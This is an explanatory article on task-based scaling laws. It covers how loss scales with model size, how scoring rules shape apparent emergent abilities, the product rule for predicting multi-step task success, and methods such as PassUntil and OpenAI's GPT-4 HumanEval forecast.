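# Task-based scaling laws: predicting success on multi-step tasks from scaling curves for their steps

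## Scaling curves, steps and whole tasks

A scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a machine-learning model's performance to the amount of resources used to train it. The best-known scaling laws predict how well large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, guess text on average. People who build, buy or regulate these models mostly want to know whether a given model can do a specific task, such as adding two long numbers or repairing a broken program. Task-based scaling laws are attempts to predict success on such tasks. Since most useful tasks take several steps, one natural approach is to chart how success on each step grows as models get larger, and use those curves to predict success on the whole task.

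### Tokens, loss and scale

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed list. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a list of 50,257 tokens. The same characters can often be split in more than one way. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "123", which the list for OpenAI's GPT-4 allows as one token, two or three. Given some text, the model assigns every token on the list a probability of coming next. To generate an answer, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text.

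Training uses the same predictions. At each position in a real text, the training program takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The result is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for 0.5, 2.30 for 0.1 and 4.61 for 0.01. The average of these values over many tokens is the per-token loss, also called cross-entropy loss, which is measured in nats. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce this loss. Researchers then measure the loss on text kept out of training.

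Scale means the size of this training effort, and it has three common measures. Parameters, written N, are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Data, written D, is the number of tokens in the training text. Compute, written C, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that running a model on one token takes about 2N operations and that computing the corrections takes about 4N more, which gives C ≈ 6ND. Chinchilla, a model that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 10^23 operations. Models trained with similar compute can differ in parameters and data. An earlier model, Gopher, took about the same compute as Chinchilla with four times the parameters and far less data.

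### The power law for loss

A scaling curve is a plot, or a fitted formula, of some measure of performance against scale. For loss, the usual formula is a power law with a floor:

L = cN^(−α) + L0

L0 is the part of the loss that scale cannot remove. It exists because text is partly unpredictable. For example, several words could sensibly follow "She opened the". The other term is the avoidable part, where c sets its size and α sets how fast it shrinks. Plotting L − L0 against N on logarithmic axes gives a straight line, which makes the formula convenient for extrapolation.

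Hoffmann and colleagues use a version with a second avoidable term, B/D^β, for the shortfall that comes from limited data. Their original fit contained errors. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published plot and obtained

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

With unlimited data, the last term vanishes and the simple power law remains, with c = 482.01, α = 0.3478 and L0 = 1.8172. Each tenfold increase in parameters then divides the avoidable part of the loss by 10^0.3478, or about 2.2. The table shows the full formula's results for three models, each with 20 tokens of data per parameter, roughly the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed compute budget according to this fit. The last column converts the loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model assigns to the correct token.

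| Parameters | Tokens | Compute | Shortfall from size | Shortfall from data | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 | 8.0% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.131 | 11.9% |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 0.072 | 0.066 | 1.955 | 14.2% |

The first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.40 and the second by only 0.18. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that when exponents are small, multiplying compute by a huge factor lowers the loss only modestly. The probabilities in the last column are low because they average over all text, including the many places where nobody could guess the next word. A sum has one right answer, so the loss floor for the answer's tokens should be close to zero, and a good enough model can give them probabilities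 near 1.

Such curves are regular, but only for well-tuned models trained by a consistent recipe. Kaplan and colleagues found smooth trends over more than six orders of magnitude of scale, using a simpler fit without a floor in which each doubling of parameters multiplied the whole loss by 0.95. They concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data as budgets rise, but Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow together. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Hoffmann formula becomes less accurate as the gap in compute widens between the small runs used for the fit and the large run to be predicted. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trace much of the trouble with small models to hyperparameters, the settings (such as the size of each adjustment) that engineers choose before training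 starts. When they tried 4 combinations of settings per model size, they could see no law. With 256, they obtained an accurate one from models as small as 4 million parameters.

### How testers score a task

Loss measures how well a model predicts. To find out whether the model can do a task, a tester needs a scoring rule, and the choice of rule affects the shape of the scaling curve.

Exact match gives 1 if the whole output is right and 0 otherwise. For 456 + 789, the output 1245 scores 1, while 1246 scores 0 even though only one digit is wrong. For multiple-choice questions, the usual rule gives 1 if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. With four options, a model with no ability still scores about 25% by guessing.

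Other rules give partial credit, and *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) uses two of them. Token edit distance is the number of tokens to insert, delete or change to turn the output into the right answer, so 1246 is one edit away from 1245 if each digit is a token. The Brier score, for a question with two options, is the squared difference between 1 and the probability on the correct option. If that probability rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the Brier score improves slightly, from 0.26 to 0.24, while the multiple-choice grade jumps from 0 to 1.

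Open-ended work such as programming has no single right answer, so testers run the model's program and count it as a pass if it behaves correctly. The pass rate is the share of attempts that pass. Of these measures, it is the closest to what a user would call the chance of success. It cannot in general be computed from the probabilities of one reference answer because, as Hu and colleagues note, many different answers may be acceptable.

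### Why falling loss leaves the tasks open

The loss is an average over all the test text, and any one task makes up very little of that text. If one token in a million were the answer to an addition problem, a model that went from giving those tokens a probability of 1% to 99% would go from useless to reliable at addition. Its overall loss would fall by less than 0.000005. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, compare this to weather, where seasonal averages are easier to forecast than the temperature on a particular day.

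Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that on 18 of them (39%), performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28 it was noisy, showed no trend, got worse, reversed direction, or stayed flat and then rose sharply. The choice of text used to measure loss could also change which of two training sets looked better. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, one looked better when they measured loss on ordinary web text, and the other when they measured it on computer code.

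However, a model's loss may well determine what it can do. In their 2026 work on small models, Lourie and colleagues rely on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data have equal capabilities if they have equal loss, whatever their size or design. This helps a developer who already has a model at a given loss and can test it, but it is much less useful for predicting what will become possible at a loss that no model has reached.

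### Emergent abilities

In the most extreme cases, small models fail a task completely and large ones succeed. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They conclude that such an ability could not have been predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores.

One of their examples is a set of problems in adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models, from 2020, scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute. The score rose clearly above chance at about 2 × 10^22 operations, in the version with 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at a larger scale, with 10^23 operations and 68 billion parameters. Ganguli and colleagues give GPT-3's figures for three-digit addition alone: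 under 1% for every model below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion, and 80% at 175 billion.

Schaeffer and colleagues identify two features of emergence in accounts like these. The first is sharpness, meaning that the ability seems to go from absent to present almost at once. The second is unpredictability, meaning that nobody can foresee the scale at which this will happen. The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A very steep curve is predictable if one knows its formula and can measure its early part, while a gentle curve that reverses direction halfway is hard to predict.

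Sharpness is also hard to judge from a few models. GPT-3 had no version between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the rise from 8% to 80% could have been sudden or gradual. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, criticize the early evidence in general for relying on too few models. They plotted many more and found smooth S-shaped curves for tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent.

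The scale at which an ability appears also varies between models. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which PaLM, a later Google model, did better than chance with only 62 billion parameters, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not. They suggest better training data and differences in design as possible reasons. They also examined six emergent tasks and found that the loss on the correct answers improved even at scales where exact match and similar scores stayed flat. In their view, however, this improvement did not let anyone predict the scale at which an ability would emerge. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that emergence is largely an artefact of scoring. The dispute continues, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents both the definition of emergence and the objection to it.

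### The question, and three kinds of prediction

A step is one part of a task, done in sequence with others. The smallest step is a single token. A component is a skill that a larger task requires and that a tester can examine separately. A composite task combines two or more components. For instance, turning "write" into "WRITING" requires producing the "-ing" form and putting it in capitals.

Suppose a task has k steps. Let p1(s), …, pk(s) be the success rates on the steps at scale s, and let P(s) be the success rate on the whole task. Researchers have measured the steps on models up to some scale s0. They want to predict P(s) for larger models and find the threshold scale, the s at which P(s) first passes a stated level such as 50%. To do this, they must extend each step's curve beyond s0 and choose a rule for combining the steps. The forecast can fail because of either the extrapolation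 or the combining rule.

Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* that progress on a capability should be predictable if someone has a valid breakdown of it into skills and each skill improves predictably. However, they think nobody is likely to have an accurate breakdown for many important capabilities, and they list as an open problem whether an approximate one is enough to find the scale at which a model learns the whole capability.

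The word "predict" covers three different exercises in this field, and evidence from one does not automatically carry over to another.

The first is prediction across model sizes. A developer trains several small models and extrapolates from their results to a large model trained the same way. The best-known case is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It also predicted the pass rate on problems from HumanEval, a set of small programming exercises, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. For the HumanEval forecasts, it left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and made a prediction for each group before training ended. The predictions were good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

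Prediction across checkpoints stays within a single training run. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training, so the number of parameters is constant while data and compute grow. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, avoided training models themselves by using published checkpoints of nine models, spaced roughly 20 billion tokens apart. They count a task as having emerged at the first checkpoint where accuracy passes a fixed threshold. This is a convenient way to see the order in which abilities emerge. But developers usually make smaller adjustments to the parameters towards the end of a run, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that this schedule should match the planned amount of data. A checkpoint from halfway through a long run is therefore not equivalent to a finished model whose training was planned to be half as long, and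 the number of tokens at which a task emerges in one run may differ from the number found with a series of finished models.

The third exercise, which Ruan and colleagues carry out, uses models that various companies have already released. It costs little and provides many more models than most laboratories could afford to train. But the models differ in data, design and training method as well as in scale, so equal compute no longer implies equal ability, as PaLM's lead over larger models showed. Ruan and colleagues address this by placing models along measures of general ability extracted from benchmark scores. Other researchers use the release date instead. A trend across release dates combines the effects of larger training runs, better methods and better data, and it continues only if their combined pace of improvement holds.

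## The product rule and the argument for prediction from parts

The simplest rule for combining steps is to multiply their success rates. If a model completes each of two steps 90% of the time, and failure at one has no bearing on the other, it completes both 81% of the time. For a task with k steps, the product rule is

P(s) = p1(s) × p2(s) × … × pk(s)

The product rule might explain emergent abilities, because a product of many gradually rising numbers can stay too close to zero to notice until all of them are fairly high.

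### From one token to many

The rule is easiest to derive for tokens. Let ℓ(N) be the per-token loss of a model with N parameters, and let L be the number of tokens in the right answer. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct token, that probability is exp(−ℓ(N)). If every token has this loss, and the program picks tokens according to the model's probabilities, the chance of a fully correct answer is

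P = exp(−ℓ(N))^L = exp(−Lℓ(N))

Multiplying the probabilities is equivalent to adding the losses. If some tokens are harder than others, the sum of all the tokens' losses replaces Lℓ(N).

The formula is exact for a single question with a single right answer, because the model computes each token's probability given the question and the tokens before it, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole answer. It becomes an approximation when a researcher uses the average loss over many questions, because the average of several exponentials differs from the exponential of the average. Schaeffer and colleagues, who used the formula to explain emergence, also assume a constant error rate and ignore answers with too many or too few tokens. They acknowledge that errors are not independent and that one step of the derivation is a loose approximation. They defend this on the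 grounds that the resulting curves look like the published ones.

In an invented family of models with N parameters, the loss on the answer's tokens is ℓ(N) = (10^8/N)^0.3, with no floor, so each tenfold increase in parameters halves the loss.

| Parameters | Loss per token | One token right | Ten tokens right | Expected wrong tokens in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^8 | 1.00 | 37% | 0.005% | 6.3 |
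| 10^9 | 0.50 | 61% | 0.7% | 3.9 |
| 10^10 | 0.25 | 78% | 8% | 2.2 |
| 10^11 | 0.13 | 88% | 28% | 1.2 |
| 10^12 | 0.06 | 94% | 53% | 0.6 |

If a tester gave the model with 10^9 parameters 100 questions with ten-token answers, the model would have about an even chance of getting none right, which would make the ability look absent. Yet the number of wrong tokens falls steadily all the way down the table.

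### What longer tasks cost

Success reaches 50% when the total loss over the answer falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Solving for N gives the threshold scale:

N50 = 10^8 × (L/0.69)^(1/0.3)

The threshold is about 3.4 × 10^8 parameters for one token and 7.3 × 10^11 for ten, more than 2,000 times as many. It grows as L^(1/0.3), so doubling the length of the answer multiplies the required parameters by ten. If the developer increases the training data in proportion, compute rises about a hundredfold. If the scaling exponent were 1 instead of 0.3, doubling the length would only double the parameters.

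*Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) illustrates the effect of length by plotting the chance that k coins all land heads against the chance that one does. The more coins there are, the more abruptly the curve rises near the end. But longer tasks do not have steeper scaling curves if the loss follows a power law. On a logarithmic axis of parameters, the curve for ten tokens is the curve for one token moved to the right by a factor of about 2,150. In the example above, success on either task rises from 10% to 90% over a 29,000-fold increase in parameters. The longer task looks more sudden because the available models cover the flat part of its curve and the beginning of the rise.

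GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8% to 80% as its parameters increased 13-fold. If the loss on the answers fell with an exponent of 0.3, the same rise would take a 3,300-fold increase. Fitting the GPT-3 figures would require an exponent of roughly 0.9, almost three times the value that Besiroglu and colleagues found for ordinary text. That is quite possible, since the loss on one task need not follow the average. But the product rule would still leave unexplained why the digits improved so quickly.

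The formula can also be turned around to give the number of steps that a model can string together. If each step succeeds with probability p, and the user wants the whole task to succeed with probability s, then

L = ln s / ln p

At 99% reliability per step, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps and an 80% chance of completing 22. At 99.9%, the figures are 693 and 223. When reliability is close to 100%, the number of steps a model can complete with a given chance of success is approximately inversely proportional to the error rate per step, so a small gain in reliability can make much longer tasks feasible. A loss floor limits the length of answers a model can reliably get right. If scaling cannot reduce the loss per token below 0.01, for instance because some reference answers are wrong, even the largest model will have less than an even chance on answers longer than 69 tokens.

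### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues considered the distorting effect of scoring rules the main cause of apparent emergence. They also gave two secondary causes: tests had too few questions to detect the small models' rare successes, and there were too few large models to show the shape of the rise.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on arithmetic with the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered to outside users (350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters). The tasks were multiplying two two-digit numbers and adding two four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. Under exact match, the models appeared to acquire the ability suddenly when the answer had four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved gradually with scale.

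They also measured exact match again, using more test questions. The resolution of a test is roughly one divided by the number of questions, so a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a test of a hundred. On the larger tests, every model, including the smallest, did better than chance. Sampling many answers to each question can also improve resolution. Finally, they compared answers of different lengths and found that accuracy fell roughly geometrically with length, while edit distance grew roughly in proportion to it.

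The comparison of lengths is the most direct evidence for the product rule, because multiplication in particular implies a geometric decline. Edit distance would improve smoothly under many other rules too, as long as the digits got better. The evidence is still weak, since it comes from two tasks and four models. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, point out that the claimed match between the formula and the data rests on visual resemblance, without error bounds or statistical tests. They also see irregularities in the edit-distance curves, and they object to the logarithmic vertical axis on which Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the results of the larger tests, because it makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look unremarkable. The logarithmic plot does show that the small models had some ability, which a forecaster needs to know, but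 somebody using the models would still see a sharp jump in success.

Berti and colleagues mainly object to edit distance itself. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. If a model answers 2724, it is one edit away from the correct answer but wrong by 7,000. Edit distance measures how closely two strings of digits match, so a model could improve its score without getting better at the hard part of addition, for example by learning to get the last digit right, which requires no carrying. A rising digit score therefore doesn't necessarily show that the model is gradually learning to add. The objection is weaker against using digit scores to predict exact match, because the product rule needs only the probability of each digit and does not depend on what the model understands.

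Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation in 2022. They noted that exact match on long answers could hide small gains as they accumulate, and so could grading only the final result of a multi-step problem. They thought this was at best a partial explanation, because it does not explain why the quality of the intermediate steps should suddenly rise above chance. They also observed jumps on classification tasks, where the model makes a single choice instead of producing a long answer.

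### The evidence from BIG-Bench

Many of the best-known emergent abilities come from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks contributed by hundreds of researchers. Schaeffer and colleagues worked from published scores because outsiders could not query most of the models at the time. They computed an emergence score for each combination of task, scoring rule and model family by dividing the total change in performance by a typical change between neighbouring model sizes. Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred scoring rules, at most 5 showed signs of emergence. They then looked at a list of emergent abilities compiled by hand by Jason Wei, who was first author on the 2022 paper. More than 92% of the BIG-Bench cases on the list appeared under two rules, exact match and the multiple-choice grade.

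The first count depends on the cutoff. According to Berti and colleagues, it included only emergence scores above 100, but four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% have an emergence score of only 8.5. The second count does not depend on this cutoff, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how often the tasks used those two scoring rules. If nearly all of them did, nearly all emergent abilities would appear under those rules whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by noting that BIG-Bench often scored a task in several ways and that the jumps did not appear under the other scoring rules. They also warn that at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about 10 model families give some 88,000 possible combinations, a few of which would look like sudden jumps by chance.

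The multiple-choice grade involves a different mechanism from the product rule, since a multiple-choice question can depend on a single step. *Emergent abilities and grokking* compares such cases to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump gets higher gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises from almost zero to near certainty within a short period. To test this explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score to rescore tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had shown emergence under the multiple-choice grade, and the emergence disappeared. Berti and colleagues count only three tasks in this test, and note that one of them, on matching Swahili and English proverbs, had shown no emergence under the original grade either.

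Wei and colleagues had run a similar check with the opposite result. They rescored three tasks that require written answers using all the measures BIG-Bench provided, including some that give partial credit, and the jump remained under each. However, scores that give partial credit can also change abruptly. BLEU, a common measure, counts the word sequences, normally up to four words long, that an output shares with a reference answer. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a perfect three-word answer can therefore score zero. In their simulations of another measure, ROUGE-L-Sum, the score dropped sharply when the per-token error rate rose from 5% to 10%.

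The early improvement in loss that Wei and colleagues found on emergent tasks fits the scoring explanation. But on the three of those tasks that require written answers, LaMDA's loss curve also bent at the scale where the visible ability appeared. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei points out that on one of these tasks, transcription involving the International Phonetic Alphabet, the loss has a large kink that would be difficult to predict from the smaller models. The product rule starts from per-token loss and treats it as smooth. If the loss itself has a kink, at least some of the suddenness does not come from the scoring rule.

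### Creating emergence on purpose

If scoring rules can produce emergence, researchers should be able to create it where nobody has reported any. Schaeffer and colleagues did this with image models. Vision researchers had not claimed emergent abilities and used less harsh scoring rules than language researchers, according to *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, an article from Stanford HAI, part of the university where Schaeffer's team worked.

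In one experiment, small networks were trained to compress photographs and reconstruct them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. But when the networks were scored by the share of test images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, and the cutoff was suitably chosen, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly.

Schaeffer and colleagues use the product rule directly in two other experiments, one with a family of networks that classified handwritten digits and one with a family that classified handwritten characters from many alphabets. In both, accuracy on single images rose gradually with network size. When they gave credit only if a network classified every image in a group correctly, the score appeared to jump, especially when they plotted only a few sizes of network.

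The experiments show that a scoring rule alone can make gradual progress look sudden, but they cannot establish that this happened in any particular language model. Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that it did. They state that their paper does not rule out real emergent abilities, and that their conclusion applies to some of the emergent abilities reported earlier.

### Smooth scores and the results that users want

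Another objection is that exact match is often the right measure. Wei gives the example of asking a chatbot for 15 + 23. The user wants 38, and it is not obvious how much credit 37 should get. CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2024 explainer from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, similarly notes that a model that can almost do a task may be little more useful than one that cannot do it at all.

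This is a good reason to keep reporting exact match, but it is not an argument against using a smoother score to predict it. Wei agrees that such a substitute would be very significant if it worked, but in his 2023 essay he had seen no substantial evidence that it did. CSET raises the related problem that researchers devised the smooth measures for these tasks after seeing the jumps. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, the computer scientist Tianshi Li similarly objected that the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues does not explain how to tell in advance which scores will rise abruptly, or when. The paper addressed the sharpness of emergence much more fully than its unpredictability. Its evidence makes advance prediction plausible, but it did not forecast the performance of an untested model.

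Later work suggests that smoother scoring removes some jumps but not others. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, scored 56 models on the probability they gave to the correct option. Progress on questions in Persian became smooth, but scores on arithmetic and on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, still rose sharply beyond a certain amount of compute. Below that point, scores on the easy and hard questions in these two tests had moved in opposite directions, so the average hid the changes.

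In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained the same small model hundreds of times with different random starting points. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some models mostly succeeding and the rest failing. The clusters remained under a continuous score, the highest loss on any single token of the answer, so exact-match scoring did not cause them. The share of training runs that succeeded changed gradually with size. A researcher who trains only one model at each size could therefore see either a sudden jump or a smooth curve, depending on luck.

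Some evidence for gradual progress does not depend on changing the scoring rule. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Sun and Wang of thousands of publicly available models, which found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. But these models come from many developers and may acquire an ability at different sizes, so pooling them would smooth out jumps within each family. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of scoring rule explains some reported cases of emergence and not others, which seems fair. Researchers now routinely check for this effect, and *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends doing so first when testing any claim of emergence, then checking the difficulty of the questions and the wording of the prompts.

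### Five premises

Even where the scoring explanation is correct, forecasting a new ability takes more than a formula that fits old results. Somebody who wants to predict a whole task from its parts, whether these are tokens, longer steps or skills, has to rely on five premises:

1. Researchers can extrapolate each part's success rate to larger models.
2. The list of parts is complete.
3. Combining the parts adds no difficulty.
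4. Failures on different parts are independent.
5. The model cannot repair a failure.

If all five premises are true, the product of the steps' extrapolated success rates gives the success rate on the whole task, and therefore also the threshold scale. The following sections describe how researchers have tested each premise.

The first premise has to hold quite precisely, because small errors grow over long tasks. Suppose a researcher knows the loss of the invented model family at 10^10 parameters and assumes it will keep falling with an exponent of 0.3, when the true exponent is 0.25. For a model with 10^12 parameters, the forecast probability of getting one token right will be 94%, and the true probability 92%. Although that forecast is good by most standards, the forecast of the threshold model size for getting 100 tokens right will be too low by a factor of eleven.

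The argument also assumes that the researcher has identified every part of the task. Suppose a task has ten known parts, each with a success rate of 95%. The product rule gives 60% for the whole task, but if the researcher has overlooked an eleventh part at which the model succeeds half the time, the true figure is 30%. *Emergent abilities and grokking* suggests that such omissions may be common, because people often do not know how to break a complex task into simpler ones before they have solved it. CSET gives the example of a RAND Corporation experiment in which groups spent hundreds of hours planning biological attacks, some with the help of a language model. It is far from clear which simpler tests would have predicted the scale at which a model becomes useful for such planning.

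The third premise can fail even with a complete list. Researchers usually measure a skill by testing it alone, and a model may do worse at it when a task requires nine other skills as well. If the success rate for each of the ten skills drops from 95% to 90%, the model completes the whole task about 35% of the time. Some theories of skills predict multiplicative emergence, in which a combination of skills appears abruptly as the individual skills improve, but these theories also have to assume something about how hard the skills are to combine.

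Independence matters because the ten success rates alone don't determine how often the model completes the whole task. It completes 95% of attempts if all the failures fall on the same 5%, but only 50% if no two failures fall on the same attempt. The product rule's 60% lies between these extremes, and it will be too low if some instances of the task are much harder than others, because failures will then cluster. The rule also underestimates success when the model can repair its mistakes. A model that notices and corrects half of its failures has an effective success rate of 97.5% on each part and completes 78% of the tasks.

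Some of these errors raise the forecast and others lower it, so they can cancel out. An accurate forecast of success on the whole task therefore does not confirm the premises behind it unless someone has also measured the parts.

The choice of parts determines which premises are most uncertain. If the parts are the tokens of a single known answer, the list is complete by definition, and each token's probability already takes the earlier tokens into account. Under exact-match scoring, a wrong token also cannot be corrected later. Almost all the uncertainty is then in the first premise, but the researcher needs a reference answer to measure the losses. If the parts are skills such as reading code or finding a bug, the researcher does not need a reference answer, and existing tests may already show how each skill improves with scale, but the forecast also depends on all the other premises.

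## Measuring success rates too small for ordinary tests

A model that answers a certain kind of question correctly 0.001% of the time will almost always score zero on a test of 100 questions. After a score of zero, a tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3%.

The difference between a 0.001% and a 3% success rate matters little to users but a great deal to forecasters. If the product rule holds and the loss falls with an exponent of 0.3, a model at 3% needs about 220 times as many parameters to reach 50%, while a model at 0.001% needs about 12,000 times as many. Researchers also can't test whether success rates can be extrapolated to larger models if every small model scores zero, because the scores show no trend.

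### PassUntil

Hu and colleagues get around this with PassUntil, a method in which a program makes the model answer a question repeatedly, checks each answer as it arrives, and stops once r answers have passed. If this took K answers, the estimated success rate is r/K. For example, two passes in 40,000 answers give 0.005%. The stopping rule saves effort because easy questions need only a few answers.

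Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 and stopped after 10,000 answers on programming problems and 100,000 on other tasks, so they could measure very small success rates but not arbitrarily small ones. Such small values of r also bias the estimates upwards. When successes are rare and r is 2, r/K averages about twice the true rate. When r is 1 and the true rate is 0.1%, it averages about seven times the true rate. The logarithms in the next step reduce the effect of this bias, because doubling a rate of 0.001% only changes its negative logarithm from 11.5 to 10.8.

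The next step is to fit a curve. If the total loss over the answer's tokens is cN^(−α), the product rule gives a success rate of P = exp(−cN^(−α)). Taking logarithms twice turns this into a straight line:

log(−log P) = log c − α log N

The line slopes downwards as success improves, and its steepness is the exponent α. The formula assumes that one correct answer is much more probable than all the others, that the loss has no floor, and that every token improves with the same exponent.

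Fitting a single line to a whole test can mislead, because questions differ in difficulty. On one programming problem, the success rate rose from 0.4% for the smallest model to 80% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On another, the three smallest models never succeeded and the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 0.8%. The average mostly reflects the easy problems until their success rates approach 100%, and then depends on hard problems that had barely affected it. Hu and colleagues therefore also fitted each question separately and averaged the predictions. Where a hard question had too few successes to fit, they extrapolated the loss on its reference answer and converted it to a success rate, using the relationship between the two that they had found on easier questions.

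They trained two series of seven models, from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, one on computer code and the other on code and general text. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. They used the six smaller models to predict the largest model's performance on HumanEval, on questions about dates, and on puzzles that describe a film in emoji.

| Test | Training data | Measured success | Predicted, one line for the test | Predicted, question by question |
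|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Code | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval | Code and text | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Dates | Code and text | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji films | Code and text | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The best-known result is the 0.05% deviation in the first row, the relative difference between 5.987% and 5.990%. Agreement that close is partly luck, because if each problem's rate rests on one or two passes, the measured average is itself uncertain by several percent. The other question-by-question predictions were off by 2.9%, 1.7% and 19%, and on the emoji puzzles the single line was more accurate. The largest model also had only 1.6 times the parameters and about 2.5 times the compute of the next largest.

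Even so, the experiment shows that small models can have measurable, steadily improving success rates on tasks where an ordinary test would record no successes. At rates this low, lucky guesses become a problem. Hu and colleagues removed 9 of their 50 emoji puzzles because the film titles were common words, such as "it", which models of every size sometimes produced by accident. Lucky guesses also make PassUntil unsuitable for multiple-choice tests.

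### OpenAI's coding forecast

OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 on HumanEval extrapolated much further, from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI used nearly the same formula:

−(mean of log P over the problems) = αC^(−k)

Here α sets the height of the curve and k is the exponent. OpenAI took the logarithm of the success rate on each problem and then averaged, whereas Hu and colleagues, who used a single line for the whole test, averaged the success rates and then took the logarithm. If every problem follows a power law with the same exponent, the average of the logarithms exactly follows a power law with that exponent too, but the logarithm of the average generally does not.

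However, a single problem with a success rate of zero makes the average infinite, so OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once, given a large number of attempts. It also left out the 15 hardest problems. It therefore forecast further progress on problems where small models already had some success, not the appearance of an ability that they lacked. OpenAI made the predictions before training ended, so it could not have chosen the formula to fit the result. But it plotted the forecast for only one of the six difficulty groups, the third easiest, and did not publish GPT-4's size or training compute, so outsiders cannot repeat the forecast.

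### Accelerated emergence

Hu and colleagues then looked at eight BIG-Bench tasks that test whether a model can pick up an odd pattern from four examples, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On five of the eight, the curve of log(−log P) against log N was concave. It bent downwards because improvement sped up as models grew, which they call accelerated emergence. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, which left too few points to judge the shape. When the curve is concave, extending a straight line from the small models would underestimate the success rates of large ones.

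They used these curves to test the idea that emergence comes from tasks having many steps. If each step i has a success rate of exp(−c_i N^(−α_i)), the product rule gives

log(−log P) = log(c_1 N^(−α_1) + c_2 N^(−α_2) + …)

The result is a straight line if all the steps improve with the same exponent, and a convex curve that flattens out if they do not. For example, suppose a task has two steps that each have a loss of 4 in a small model, with exponents of 0.6 and 0.2. The combined exponent starts at their average, 0.40. After a hundredfold increase in parameters, most of the remaining loss comes from the slower-improving step, and the combined exponent falls to 0.25. A product of such steps can never give a concave curve, so Hu and colleagues conclude that multiple steps do not explain accelerated emergence.

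The proof is correct. Adding a loss floor to the steps would not make the multi-step explanation work, because a floor also flattens the curve. But the conclusion depends on every step following a power law. If models learn one step suddenly, that step's curve is concave, and the product can be too.

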